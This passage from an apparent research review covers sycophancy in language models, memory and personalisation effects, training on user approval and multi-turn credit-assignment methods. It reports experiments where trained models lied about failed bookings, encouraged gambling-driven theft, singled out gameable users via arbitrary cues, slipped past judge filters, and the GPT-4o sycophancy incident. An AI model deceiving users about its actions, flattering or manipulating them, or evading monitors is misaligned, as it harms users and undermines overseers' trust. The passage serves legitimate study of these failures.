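If the position is 3 and the limit is 5, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v*, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 5 or more, nothing changes. Lu and colleagues set the limit near the assistant's typical position and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

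Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a persona to elicit harmful answers. Scores for instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the limit using these same measures, so results on a fresh test might be somewhat worse. None of the four benchmarks measures fiction or role-play, where the user may want the model to leave the assistant persona, so a decline there could easily go undetected.

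The evidence for long conversations comes from a handful of replays with the same user messages. With capping, Qwen still comforted the isolated user but suggested contact with other people. The three models Lu and colleagues tested were not frontier models and did not use step-by-step reasoning, so the figures may not apply to the models most people use.

### Stored memories and personal context

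A model may also behave differently because of what an application tells it about the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten personal conflicts, each adapted from a different forum post. Readers had judged the person who wrote each post to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

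With no context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such replies 30% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 36% and GPT 4.1 Mini 73%. A memory profile, a short digest of the student's two weeks, raised these rates by 45, 33 and 16 percentage points respectively. The full conversations raised them by only 12, 2 and 4. The prompt containing the profile also included an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues suspect contributed to the difference. Llama 4 Scout's rate rose 25 points with the conversations but did not change significantly with the profile. The rate for GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, did not change significantly with either.

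Unrelated conversations with no personal details also raised the rate, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. But in a larger study of 14 models, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and coding questions lowered the rate of unwarranted agreement slightly, by 1.45 points. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the question, raised it by 6.97 points, while a profile of someone else had little effect. The user's profile raised the rate in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

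The profile also had less effect when it was further from the user's message. With 32,000 tokens of unrelated questions between them, it added 3.87 points instead of 6.97. This may be the same dilution that weakens instructions, though here it helps the user. A product that reinserts its notes before each question keeps them where they have the most effect.

Personal context can make a model warmer towards a user without making it more likely to accept their view of a situation. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personalised replies to interpersonal conflicts were more emotionally validating in 7 of 9 models, but were not consistently more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. When users made open-ended requests for advice, personalised replies accepted their framing less often.

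The largest effects come from what memory systems leave out. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote short conversations in which a user voices a plausible misconception, then asked the model a question that the misconception would lead it to answer wrongly. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the user's answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched in 5.7% of cases when it was given the full earlier conversation, 41.2% when it was given notes from Mem0, a commercial memory system, and 34.3% and 18.1% with two competing systems. On science questions, the rates stayed below 4%.

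The same model with the same training thus held its position when it could read the whole conversation, but often abandoned it when it read a few notes instead. Bensal and colleagues trace much of the problem to the step that extracts the notes, which tends to keep the user's claims and drop the assistant's corrections. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). The rate fell to 6.9% when the user had openly accepted the correction, because the retraction then came from the user.

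A model with memory can also distort the record by confirming something it never stored. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes tests of this, in which the user mentions a memory and the model's store contains nothing like it.

Better notes recover much of the loss without retraining. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's extraction with a summary of about the same length that kept what both speakers said. The rate on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and accuracy on a separate test of factual recall rose slightly. In Ana's case, such a summary would probably have kept the original advice to phone her brother. But their version can't reconcile a new summary with older ones, and they expect it to get worse as summaries accumulate and contradict one another.

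## What happens when models are trained on immediate approval?

The cheapest judgement of a reply comes from the person who asked for it. Users of ChatGPT and Claude can rate replies for free with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a developer who trains on these ratings can expect a product that people like better. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) go further and train on whatever the user writes next, such as a complaint about the format. But users usually rate a reply before they have seen its consequences, and they often hope for a particular answer.

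Approval can fail as a training signal in two ways. When people rate faulty and sound replies equally, approval gives no information about the fault, and training on it leaves the fault about as common as before. When people rate faulty replies higher than sound ones, approval is biased, and the fault becomes more common as training continues. A developer can make up for the missing information by adding another signal that distinguishes faulty replies from sound ones, but to correct a bias, that signal must also outweigh the approval.

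### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns when it is trained only on user approval. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, converse with a language model that played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chat model on both groups with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only replies marked good or bad, not pairs of answers to the same message. The updated model held the next batch of conversations, and they repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

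The conversations came from four settings and lasted one or two turns.

| Setting | Turns | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | 1 | Support for a habit such as gambling, drinking or theft | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Help with a booking | 2 | Good news, although the booking has failed | To lie about the booking or steer the user away from it |
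| Advice on a risky action | 2 | Advice that led to the action, which the simulation makes pleasant | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, apart from some advice on risky actions and a tendency to agree about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy-like conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a scratch-card habit asked whether she could take medication from work, sell it, and replace it after a win. The trained model called the plan clever and told her to keep an eye on the inventory.

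The booking setting tests whether the model is honest about what it has just done. The model calls a booking tool, the tool returns an error, and the user sees neither the call nor the error. Simulated users tended to give low ratings to replies that mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to act as if it had not tried yet, or to raise doubts about the trip, such as concerns about the weather in New York. A real traveller might learn the truth only at the check-in desk, long after rating the reply. This delay is only part of the problem, because a rater who could see the tool's output would have caught the lie immediately.

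### Singling out the users who reward it

Every user in those runs gave exploitable ratings, which seems unlikely among people seeking therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed two kinds of simulated user in the therapy-like setting. "Gameable" users rewarded the model for encouraging their habit, while the others rewarded it for sound advice. Each conversation began with a note about the user's character, similar to what a memory feature might provide.

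Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The other 98% rewarded appropriate advice, so the model lost no reward by giving it to them.

The model could learn to pick out gameable users from an arbitrary cue. In one version, half the users were gameable and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage people who liked red. It learned this faster than when the notes described gameable users as gullible, perhaps because that description makes a safety-trained model more careful. In another version, both kinds of user opened with the same message, so the model had to tell them apart from what they wrote afterwards. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

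A harm confined to a few users is also hard to find with general tests. On public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users had been gameable, there was no difference. Testers see only good behavior if their prompts don't contain the cue that triggers the harmful behavior.

### Safety data and judges

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into every round of training, up to 75% of the material, but this reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. It did improve the models' scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the added safety data worked.

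The other remedy was to use GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before the chat model could train on them. Williams and colleagues tried a general question about harm, a written constitution, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Judges often helped, but no version was best in every case.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from learning to claim falsely that a booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge was given the tool's error, and its instructions listed hiding such errors as an example of deception. It still missed the subtler steering of users, as it did in the advice on risky actions.

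In the therapy-like and political conversations, the judge removed most of the clear harm, as intended. The model still became harmful after training on borderline conversations that had passed the filter. This fits the evidence that traits spread beyond the material a model learned them from. Williams and colleagues saw another case of this when a model trained only on the risky-action setting consistently lied about bookings.

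They also had a trained model reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying. The model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when that required misreading the user's situation. Such reasoning may not reflect what actually produced the reply, so it is weak evidence of the model's intent. But it suggests that an overseer who searches the reasoning for an admitted wish to manipulate will miss most cases.

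These experiments show that models trained on flawed feedback learn to exploit the flaws with very little searching. They don't show how often real users give such feedback, because all the users were simulated and Williams and colleagues designed the feedback to be gameable. The booking tool always failed, and its error message came with an instruction not to suggest buying after an error, which may have pushed the model towards discouraging the purchase. The main model had only 8 billion parameters, although problematic behaviour also rose in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion. Exploratory runs with horizons of up to ten steps were unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm than runs with horizons of one or two steps, so the experiments provide little evidence about slow manipulation.

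### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

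OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes training with several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT.

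OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial alone. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". On this account, the primary signal had outweighed the bias toward sycophancy in others, and nobody noticed when that balance changed.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. The company gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But these trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they probably had the same bias as the reward the model had just been trained on. Results on the company's standard test sets were also generally good, and none of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off,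 but they were more concerned with its tone and style and did not explicitly raise sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favourable results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to letting behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. In its first explanation, OpenAI had promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which covers a longer period but still rewards the model for satisfying users.

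The case is good evidence that an approval signal can pass a professional review. It is weaker evidence about how much harm the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback did, because OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no figures or comparison with a model trained on everything except that feedback.

### How people rate advice that takes their side

A researcher can test whether approval is biased by giving similar people different advice and collecting their ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments of this kind with 2,405 participants in the United States.

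In a study of 11 AI models, replies affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 posts about personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the author to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author 51% of the time on average.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on seven-point scales.

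| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

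In the live chat, participants who used the sycophantic model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Participants also trusted the sycophantic models 6–9% more, depending on the experiment and the kind of trust. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

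Neither using a neutral tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI weakened the effect on their judgement. Participants often described the sycophantic models as objective or fair, so a developer could not expect them to rate the replies lower for flattery.

The sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair a relationship, but they also received higher ratings. If a developer used these ratings as rewards, training would favor them. Ana's second session, in which the model told her there was no rush to phone her brother, would probably score well.

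The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because they found that people often took a neutral reply as approval. Part of the gap may therefore come from a dislike of criticism, and a reply that questioned the user's part in the quarrel more gently might narrow it. The experiments also measured people's intentions just after one conversation, so they could not show whether people acted on them.

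### Approval in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the same pattern in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, using language models to read and classify them to protect users' privacy. They searched for conversations that could lead a user to believe something false, to leave moral judgements to the model, or to hand over actions that depend on personal values, such as what to write to a partner. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they could seldom tell from a transcript what the user truly values or went on to do.

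Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two kinds each occurred in 0.01% to 0.1%. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations daily. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

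Sharma and colleagues found that in conversations with a moderate or severe risk of false beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophantic agreement, while outright fabrication was rare. Most of these conversations escalated. A user asked the model to confirm a suspicion, the model did, and the user built a larger theory on the answer. Conversations in which users handed over judgements or actions were usually steadier, and users kept returning for the next verdict or the next message to send.

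Some users also showed signs of dependence. In one group of conversations, users asked for guidance before nearly every action, including whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance involved users who had lost or rejected other sources of support.

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment had a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This held across subjects, so it does not simply reflect users being happier with conversations about some subjects than others.

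When the transcript showed that harm had followed, users who had evidently adopted a false belief still rated the conversation above the baseline, but users who had acted or judged against their own values rated it well below. Much of that drop arises because the researchers identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, such as a user writing that a message they had sent, drafted by the model, did not sound like them. Even so, the contrast is informative, because people can mark down a reply they have come to regret but have no reason to mark down one that left them with a false belief they still hold.

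The thumbs data cannot show that users preferred the disempowering reply to a better one, because they were not shown both. Users who leave ratings are also self-selected, and some may have had good reasons to like getting the direct answer they asked for. Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations rose during 2025, most sharply around June, but Sharma and colleagues cannot separate changes in the models from changes in who left ratings and what they were willing to disclose.

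The study also examines each transcript separately, so it cannot follow a person from one conversation to the next. What looks like a one-time request for a script might be that person's fortieth, and a conversation that looks harmful might have had no effect.

### How a small preference grows

Whether these ratings do damage in training depends on how they relate to the replies the model already produces. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition. Take a message that reveals a false belief, and let *p* be the share of the starting model's replies that agree with it. Standard training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model has an ideal solution, in which the probability of each reply is multiplied by e^(β*r*) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here *r* is the reply's reward, and β is how hard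 training pushes towards high rewards. The share of agreeing replies then changes by

*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*,

where *m*₁ is the average of e^(β*r*) among agreeing replies, *m*₀ is the average among the rest, and *Z* is the average over all replies. Sycophancy increases exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. With gentle training, this simply means that agreeing replies have the higher average reward.

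Suppose that 30% of replies agree with the false belief, and that each scores 0.2 higher than any correction. The share of agreeing replies rises to 34% with β = 1, 54% with β = 5, and 76% with β = 10. If all replies scored equally, the share would stay at 30% at any β. A slight bias in the scores can therefore do more damage than scores that carry no information, and the damage grows with the amount of optimisation.

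Training can raise sycophancy even if agreeing replies score no better on average than other replies. When β is large, the highest rewards dominate the averages *m*₁ and *m*₀, so a few agreeing replies with exceptional scores can be enough. The formula also shows why a model that almost never agrees with the false belief is fairly safe under gentle training, since *p* is close to zero. Repeated training can weaken this protection, because each round starts from the model the last one produced. That may be how a well-behaved model became harmful so quickly in the experiments on simulated thumbs ratings.

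In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards were often higher for agreement, and that this gap predicted the direction in which behaviour changed. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. To apply the penalty, a developer needs to know when the user is wrong, which is easier to judge in a calculation than in a family quarrel.

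Sharma and colleagues tested a real preference model in a similar way. They wrote 360 conversations designed to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. This method, called best-of-*N*, has much the same effect as training, with a larger *N* in place of a larger β. If the preference model favoured disempowering replies, they would be more common among its picks than among all the replies.

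Using a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to choose from up to 32 replies neither substantially raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering replies. On these prompts, the model's scores were nearly uninformative about whether a reply was disempowering. The grader that labelled replies as disempowering was noisy and sometimes gave different labels to replies that appeared similar, so the test could have missed a weak preference. The prompts were also synthetic and chosen to be difficult. Still, the result differs clearly from the thumbs data, in which disempowering conversations were rated better than average.

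Evidence from the preference data that developers train on is similarly mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded replies in three public collections of human comparisons and found that people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one in all three. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where Anthropic's crowd workers had chosen the more helpful reply, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which gathered judgements in five countries to study differences in values. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right, and agreeing in those cases is not a fault.

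The averages obscure a strong bias in some cases. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The collections differ in their examples and users, and also in what people were asked to judge. Members of the public voting for the answer they like in Chatbot Arena seem to reward being told they are right about a quarrel, unlike the annotators in Community Alignment, a study of values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even warranted agreement can mislead a model, because when many users are correct, it may learn that agreement itself is rewarded.

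Using an AI judge does not necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that would lead an AI judge to prefer sycophantic replies. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps with scoring instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. This effect is small given that they had picked the values to produce it, and values drawn at random moved the rate in both directions.

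The evidence for bias is therefore strongest when people rate advice about their own conduct. The experiments on real conflicts show this bias directly, and the thumbs data and Chatbot Arena votes are consistent with it. Training on more of these ratings would make the problem worse. Comparisons by paid raters, and the preference models trained on them, are much closer to uninformative about the same faults, although the Chatbot Arena figures show that a modest average bias can hide a large one on a particular kind of question.

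Immediate approval is mostly uninformative about a reply's later effects, because the user doesn't know about them yet. It is biased toward harmful replies when they are more pleasant at first, such as a false report that a flight is booked. Ratings can reflect this harm only if the user discovers it and comes back to report it. If a user gives a drafted message a thumbs-up, sends it and regrets it, but never reopens the conversation, the thumbs-up stays in the data.

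## How can a judgement of a whole conversation be divided among its turns?

A verdict on a whole conversation doesn't show which replies led to it, but training has to raise or lower the probability of each reply separately. Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each turn contributed to the result.

Suppose a man asks a model to plan a weekend away with his mother and forgets to say that she uses a wheelchair. In conversation A, the model first asks who is travelling. It later suggests a hotel with steps at the door, he objects, and it finds another. The finished plan works, and a rater gives the conversation a 1. In conversation B, the model writes a plan straight away. The plan includes a level garden that would suit his mother, but the rest requires climbing stairs, and the rater gives the conversation a 0. Good training would encourage the opening question and the garden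 and discourage the first hotel. The two scores don't show which parts of each conversation were good or bad, so a training method has to get that information from more conversations or from judgements of individual turns.

### Who judges the conversation

Comparing two complete conversations takes people much longer than choosing between two replies. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that the usual public datasets therefore consist mostly of single replies, or of pairs of conversations identical up to the last turn. A reward model can learn from such pairs how a last reply should fit the conversation before it, but it can't learn to prefer a good history to a bad one, because both conversations in a pair have the same history.

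Li and colleagues made pairs of conversations that differ at several turns. They took the opening of a recorded conversation and continued it twice, for up to five turns, with Gemini 1.5 Pro playing both the user and the assistant. In one version, the assistant answered normally. In the other, a program altered each user message before the assistant received it, so that the reply fell short of the user's request. The transcript kept the original messages, so the assistant's replies in the second version were visibly worse at each of these turns.

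They added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to score the better conversation in each pair higher. To test this reward model, they had a chat model write two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns and used the reward model to pick which reply to continue with. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting conversations to those produced using a reward model trained without the new pairs, and the gap generally widened with more candidates.

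No person labelled the new pairs, and the same model wrote the conversations and judged the outcome. The worse conversation also contains a poor reply at every new turn, so a reward model can identify it by adding up poor replies. It doesn't have to detect the fault that matters most for consistency, which is two replies that are each fine alone but contradict each other.

### The same credit for every turn

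The simplest way to use a final score is to give it to every turn. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, does this after comparing several conversations that start from the same request. If conversation *i* ends with reward *R*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that every turn of the conversation then receives this same advantage. For A and B, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5. Every reply in A therefore gets +1, including the hotel with the steps, and every reply in B gets −1, including the garden.

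These errors partly cancel over many conversations. If inaccessible hotels usually lead to worse plans, they will appear more often in conversations that score 0, and training will discourage them. GRPO's credit is right on average but noisy, because a reply's credit depends on everything that happens after it.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, trace some of the noise to the group average. GRPO compares the final reward with the average from the start of the conversation, but it would be better to compare it with the average from the point the conversation has reached. Suppose plans succeed half the time from the start, and 90% of the time once the user has mentioned the wheelchair. After that point, an ordinary reply that improves nothing still gets an average credit of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 before scaling. They show that the extra variance in the training update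 is proportional to the square of the gap between the two averages. In their experiment with a model that searches for information, the gap could become much larger as they allowed more turns. They connect the gap with the sudden collapses in reward that occur when developers use GRPO on long interactions.

Some methods give later turns more credit by discounting. The discounted return at turn *t* is

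*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where *r*ₜ is the reward at turn *t* and γ is a number slightly below 1. If the only reward is a 1 at the end of a ten-turn conversation and γ is 0.95, the last reply has a return of 1 and the first has 0.95⁹, or about 0.63. The question that saved the trip would then get less credit than the goodbye. Discounting suits effects that fade with time, but with a single final score, it only shifts credit towards the end. It becomes more informative when there are scores along the way.

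### Preferences between complete conversations

A method can also work without numerical scores. Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), which Shani and colleagues developed for their teaching experiment, has the model hold two conversations from the same starting point. A preference model, trained beforehand on pairs of complete conversations, estimates the probability that the first is better.

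To credit a single reply, MTPO uses a new version of the Q-function. Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected probability that a conversation continuing from reply *a*, given after the conversation so far, *s*, will beat a fresh conversation by the current model, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The fresh conversation begins at the first turn and may never pass through *s*. In the trip example, a graceful apology for the hotel would be compared with conversations that needed no apology.

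A second model, called a critic, learns to predict the value of each state, V(*s*), from the conversation so far. The reply's advantage is Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*), so a reply gets credit only for improving on what the critic expected at that point. In the theoretical version of the method, the new probability of a reply is proportional to

μ(*a* | *s*)^(αη) · π(*a* | *s*)^(1 − αη) · e^(ηQ(*s*, *a*)),

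where μ is the starting model, π is the current one, η is the size of the training step and α is the strength of the penalty. Shani and colleagues prove that repeating this update leads to a policy that no other policy beats on average, once the comparison includes the penalty. Game theorists call such a policy a Nash equilibrium.

In the teaching experiment, Gemini Ultra compared the finished lessons. A 3-billion-parameter teacher trained with a variant of MTPO won 95.9% of comparisons against one with only supervised fine-tuning, and 86.1% against one trained by multi-turn RLHF, which first turns the preferences into a fixed reward. Shani and colleagues suggest that the fixed reward does worse because it reflects only conversations by the original model, whereas MTPO keeps comparing conversations from the current version of the model.

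In a second experiment, the model sold cars to a simulated customer, and the true reward was the sale price. MTPO reached an average of 58.6 from preferences alone, compared with 53.2 for multi-turn RLHF and 58.4 for ordinary reinforcement learning on the price. So comparing whole conversations lost very little information here. But the models were small and old, and in the teaching experiment Gemini Ultra had also supplied the training preferences. The critic is another weakness, because it learns from the same final verdicts, and errors in its estimates for unfinished conversations cause turns to get the wrong credit.

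### Two futures from the same point

REFUEL, a method from Gao and colleagues, needs no critic. The current model talks with a simulated user, and a program picks a turn at random. The model then writes a second reply at that turn, and both versions continue to the end. A reward model scores each complete conversation. Because the two conversations are identical up to the chosen turn, the difference in their final scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in Q between the two replies.

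Let *a* and *b* be the replies and *R*ₐ and *R*_b the final scores. Training adjusts the new model, π′, to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

[ (1/η) · ( ln(π′(*a* | *s*) / π(*a* | *s*)) − ln(π′(*b* | *s*) / π(*b* | *s*)) ) − (*R*ₐ − *R*_b) ]².

Training shifts the odds of choosing one reply over another according to the difference in their final scores. Suppose asking who is travelling leads to a good plan 80% of the time and planning straight away does so 30% of the time. If the two replies are equally likely at first and η is 2, the odds in favour of asking become e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.7 to 1. Between the two, the model then chooses to ask 73% of the time, up from 50%.

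A single pair is weak evidence, however. If final scores can only be 1 or 0, asking would score higher than the worse reply in 56% of pairs, the same in 38%, and lower in 6%. The regression needs many pairs to average out this luck.

REFUEL differs from ordinary training in two ways, which Gao and colleagues tested separately. It trains on the model's own conversations instead of recorded ones, and it trains replies at any turn, scored by how the conversation ends, instead of only the last reply. The table shows win rates in percent against the original 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over five turns, with the fifth-turn rate in brackets.

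| Source of the earlier turns | Only the last reply trained | Replies at any turn trained |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded conversations | 51.5 (48.4) | 54.2 (54.6) |
| The model's own conversations | 54.2 (57.8) | 56.6 (58.6) |

Each change alone added about 2.7 points to the average. At the fifth turn, practising on its own conversations helped the model more than looking ahead did. These differences are small for a test with 500 prompts, where a win rate at one turn has a standard error of about 2 points.

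REFUEL's success against the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was also limited to the fourth and fifth turns, where the smaller model was ahead by 4.2 and 3.2 points. At the first turn, the larger model had a win rate of 70.4%, compared with 55.2% for REFUEL.

In another test, the user's questions came from a dataset and did not depend on the model's replies. REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons on UltraInteract, a set of reasoning tasks, while training only the last reply of the model's own conversations won 73.4%. Looking ahead from recorded histories won 34.4%, far worse than the original model. Scoring the future can therefore make a model worse when it starts from histories that the model would not have produced.

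### Splitting one score into many

If only one score exists for a conversation and nobody can replay it, a method can try to divide the score. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) describes the usual constraint, which is that the turn rewards should add up to the final score:

*R*(conversation) ≈ *r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … + *r*(*s*_T, *a*_T).

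The score of a single conversation doesn't show how much each turn contributed. A final score of 7 over ten turns could mean that each turn contributed 0.7, or that the last turn contributed all 7. With many conversations, a reward model can learn which kinds of reply tend to appear in the high-scoring ones. Another method, RUDDER, trains a model to predict, after each turn, what the final score will be, and credits the turn with the change in the prediction.

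*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses a language model to divide a conversation's rating among its turns. The data were 1,656 video conversations between people, averaging 31 minutes. After each conversation, each person rated how positive they had felt. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3-mini the transcript and the listener's rating and told it to distribute the rating over the speaker's turns, so that the parts added up to the total. In a second version, they also described the listener's face and voice at each turn. A smaller model learned to predict these turn scores from text alone, and its predictions were used as the reward to train a Llama 2 chat model.

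For the language model's splits, the mean squared error between the total of the predicted turn scores and the true rating was about 25, compared with 172 for the best method that used only the final rating. RUDDER's error was 286, worse than guessing the average rating every time.

But a correct total doesn't mean the credit went to the right turns. When o3-mini had only the transcript, the resulting turn scores were no higher for turns where the listener looked pleased than for other turns. With descriptions of the listener's face and voice, the scores for those turns were slightly higher than for the others. In one conversation, a speaker asked whether the listener had finished college. The text-only version scored the question as neutral or mildly positive, but the version with the listener's reactions scored it as clearly negative. A chat model usually has only text, so it would miss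 this kind of discomfort.

Crowd workers then read replies from several systems and chose the one they would most like to talk to again. They picked the original Llama 2 in 16% of cases, the text-only version in 20% and the version with reactions in 21%. They picked an earlier method with hand-designed rules for reading facial expressions in 23%, and one that relied only on the sum constraint in 2%. These figures come from a single training run of each system. Small changes to the wording of the prompt can also change the splits considerably, which is a serious problem if a developer wants to know why training encouraged a particular reply.

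### Sampling what could happen next

A developer can test each reply by continuing the conversation from it several times, rather than asking a model which turns mattered. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated user to supply the later user messages, then averages the scores of the complete conversations, including the history before the reply. This average is the reply's "multiturn-aware reward". REFUEL compares replies in a similar way but uses only one continuation for each, which gives a less steady estimate than averaging several.

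For the trip, suppose the model continues the conversation several times from each of two openings. Conversations that begin by asking who is travelling average 0.8, and those that begin with a full plan average 0.3. Each opening's score is its difference from the mean of the two, 0.55, so the question gets +0.25 and the early plan gets −0.25. Repeating the test at the turn where the model suggested a hotel would give the hotel with steps a negative score, even though conversation A ended well.

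With four continuations for each opening and final scores of 1 or 0, the worse opening would get the higher average score about 3% of the time, down from 6% with one continuation. Ties would fall from 38% to 9%. The main drawback is the amount of text that has to be generated. Testing four replies at each of ten turns, with four continuations per reply, takes 160 continuations. If each runs for another five turns, the model has to write 800 more replies to learn from one ten-turn conversation, and the simulated user has to write about as many messages.

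On three tasks, including writing a document together, *CollabLLM* improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over the baselines, and language model judges rated its interactivity 46.3% higher. Wu, Galley and colleagues also ran a study with 201 people, in which it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Few credit assignment methods have been tested on this many people, though satisfaction at the end of a task misses the same problems as any other form of approval.

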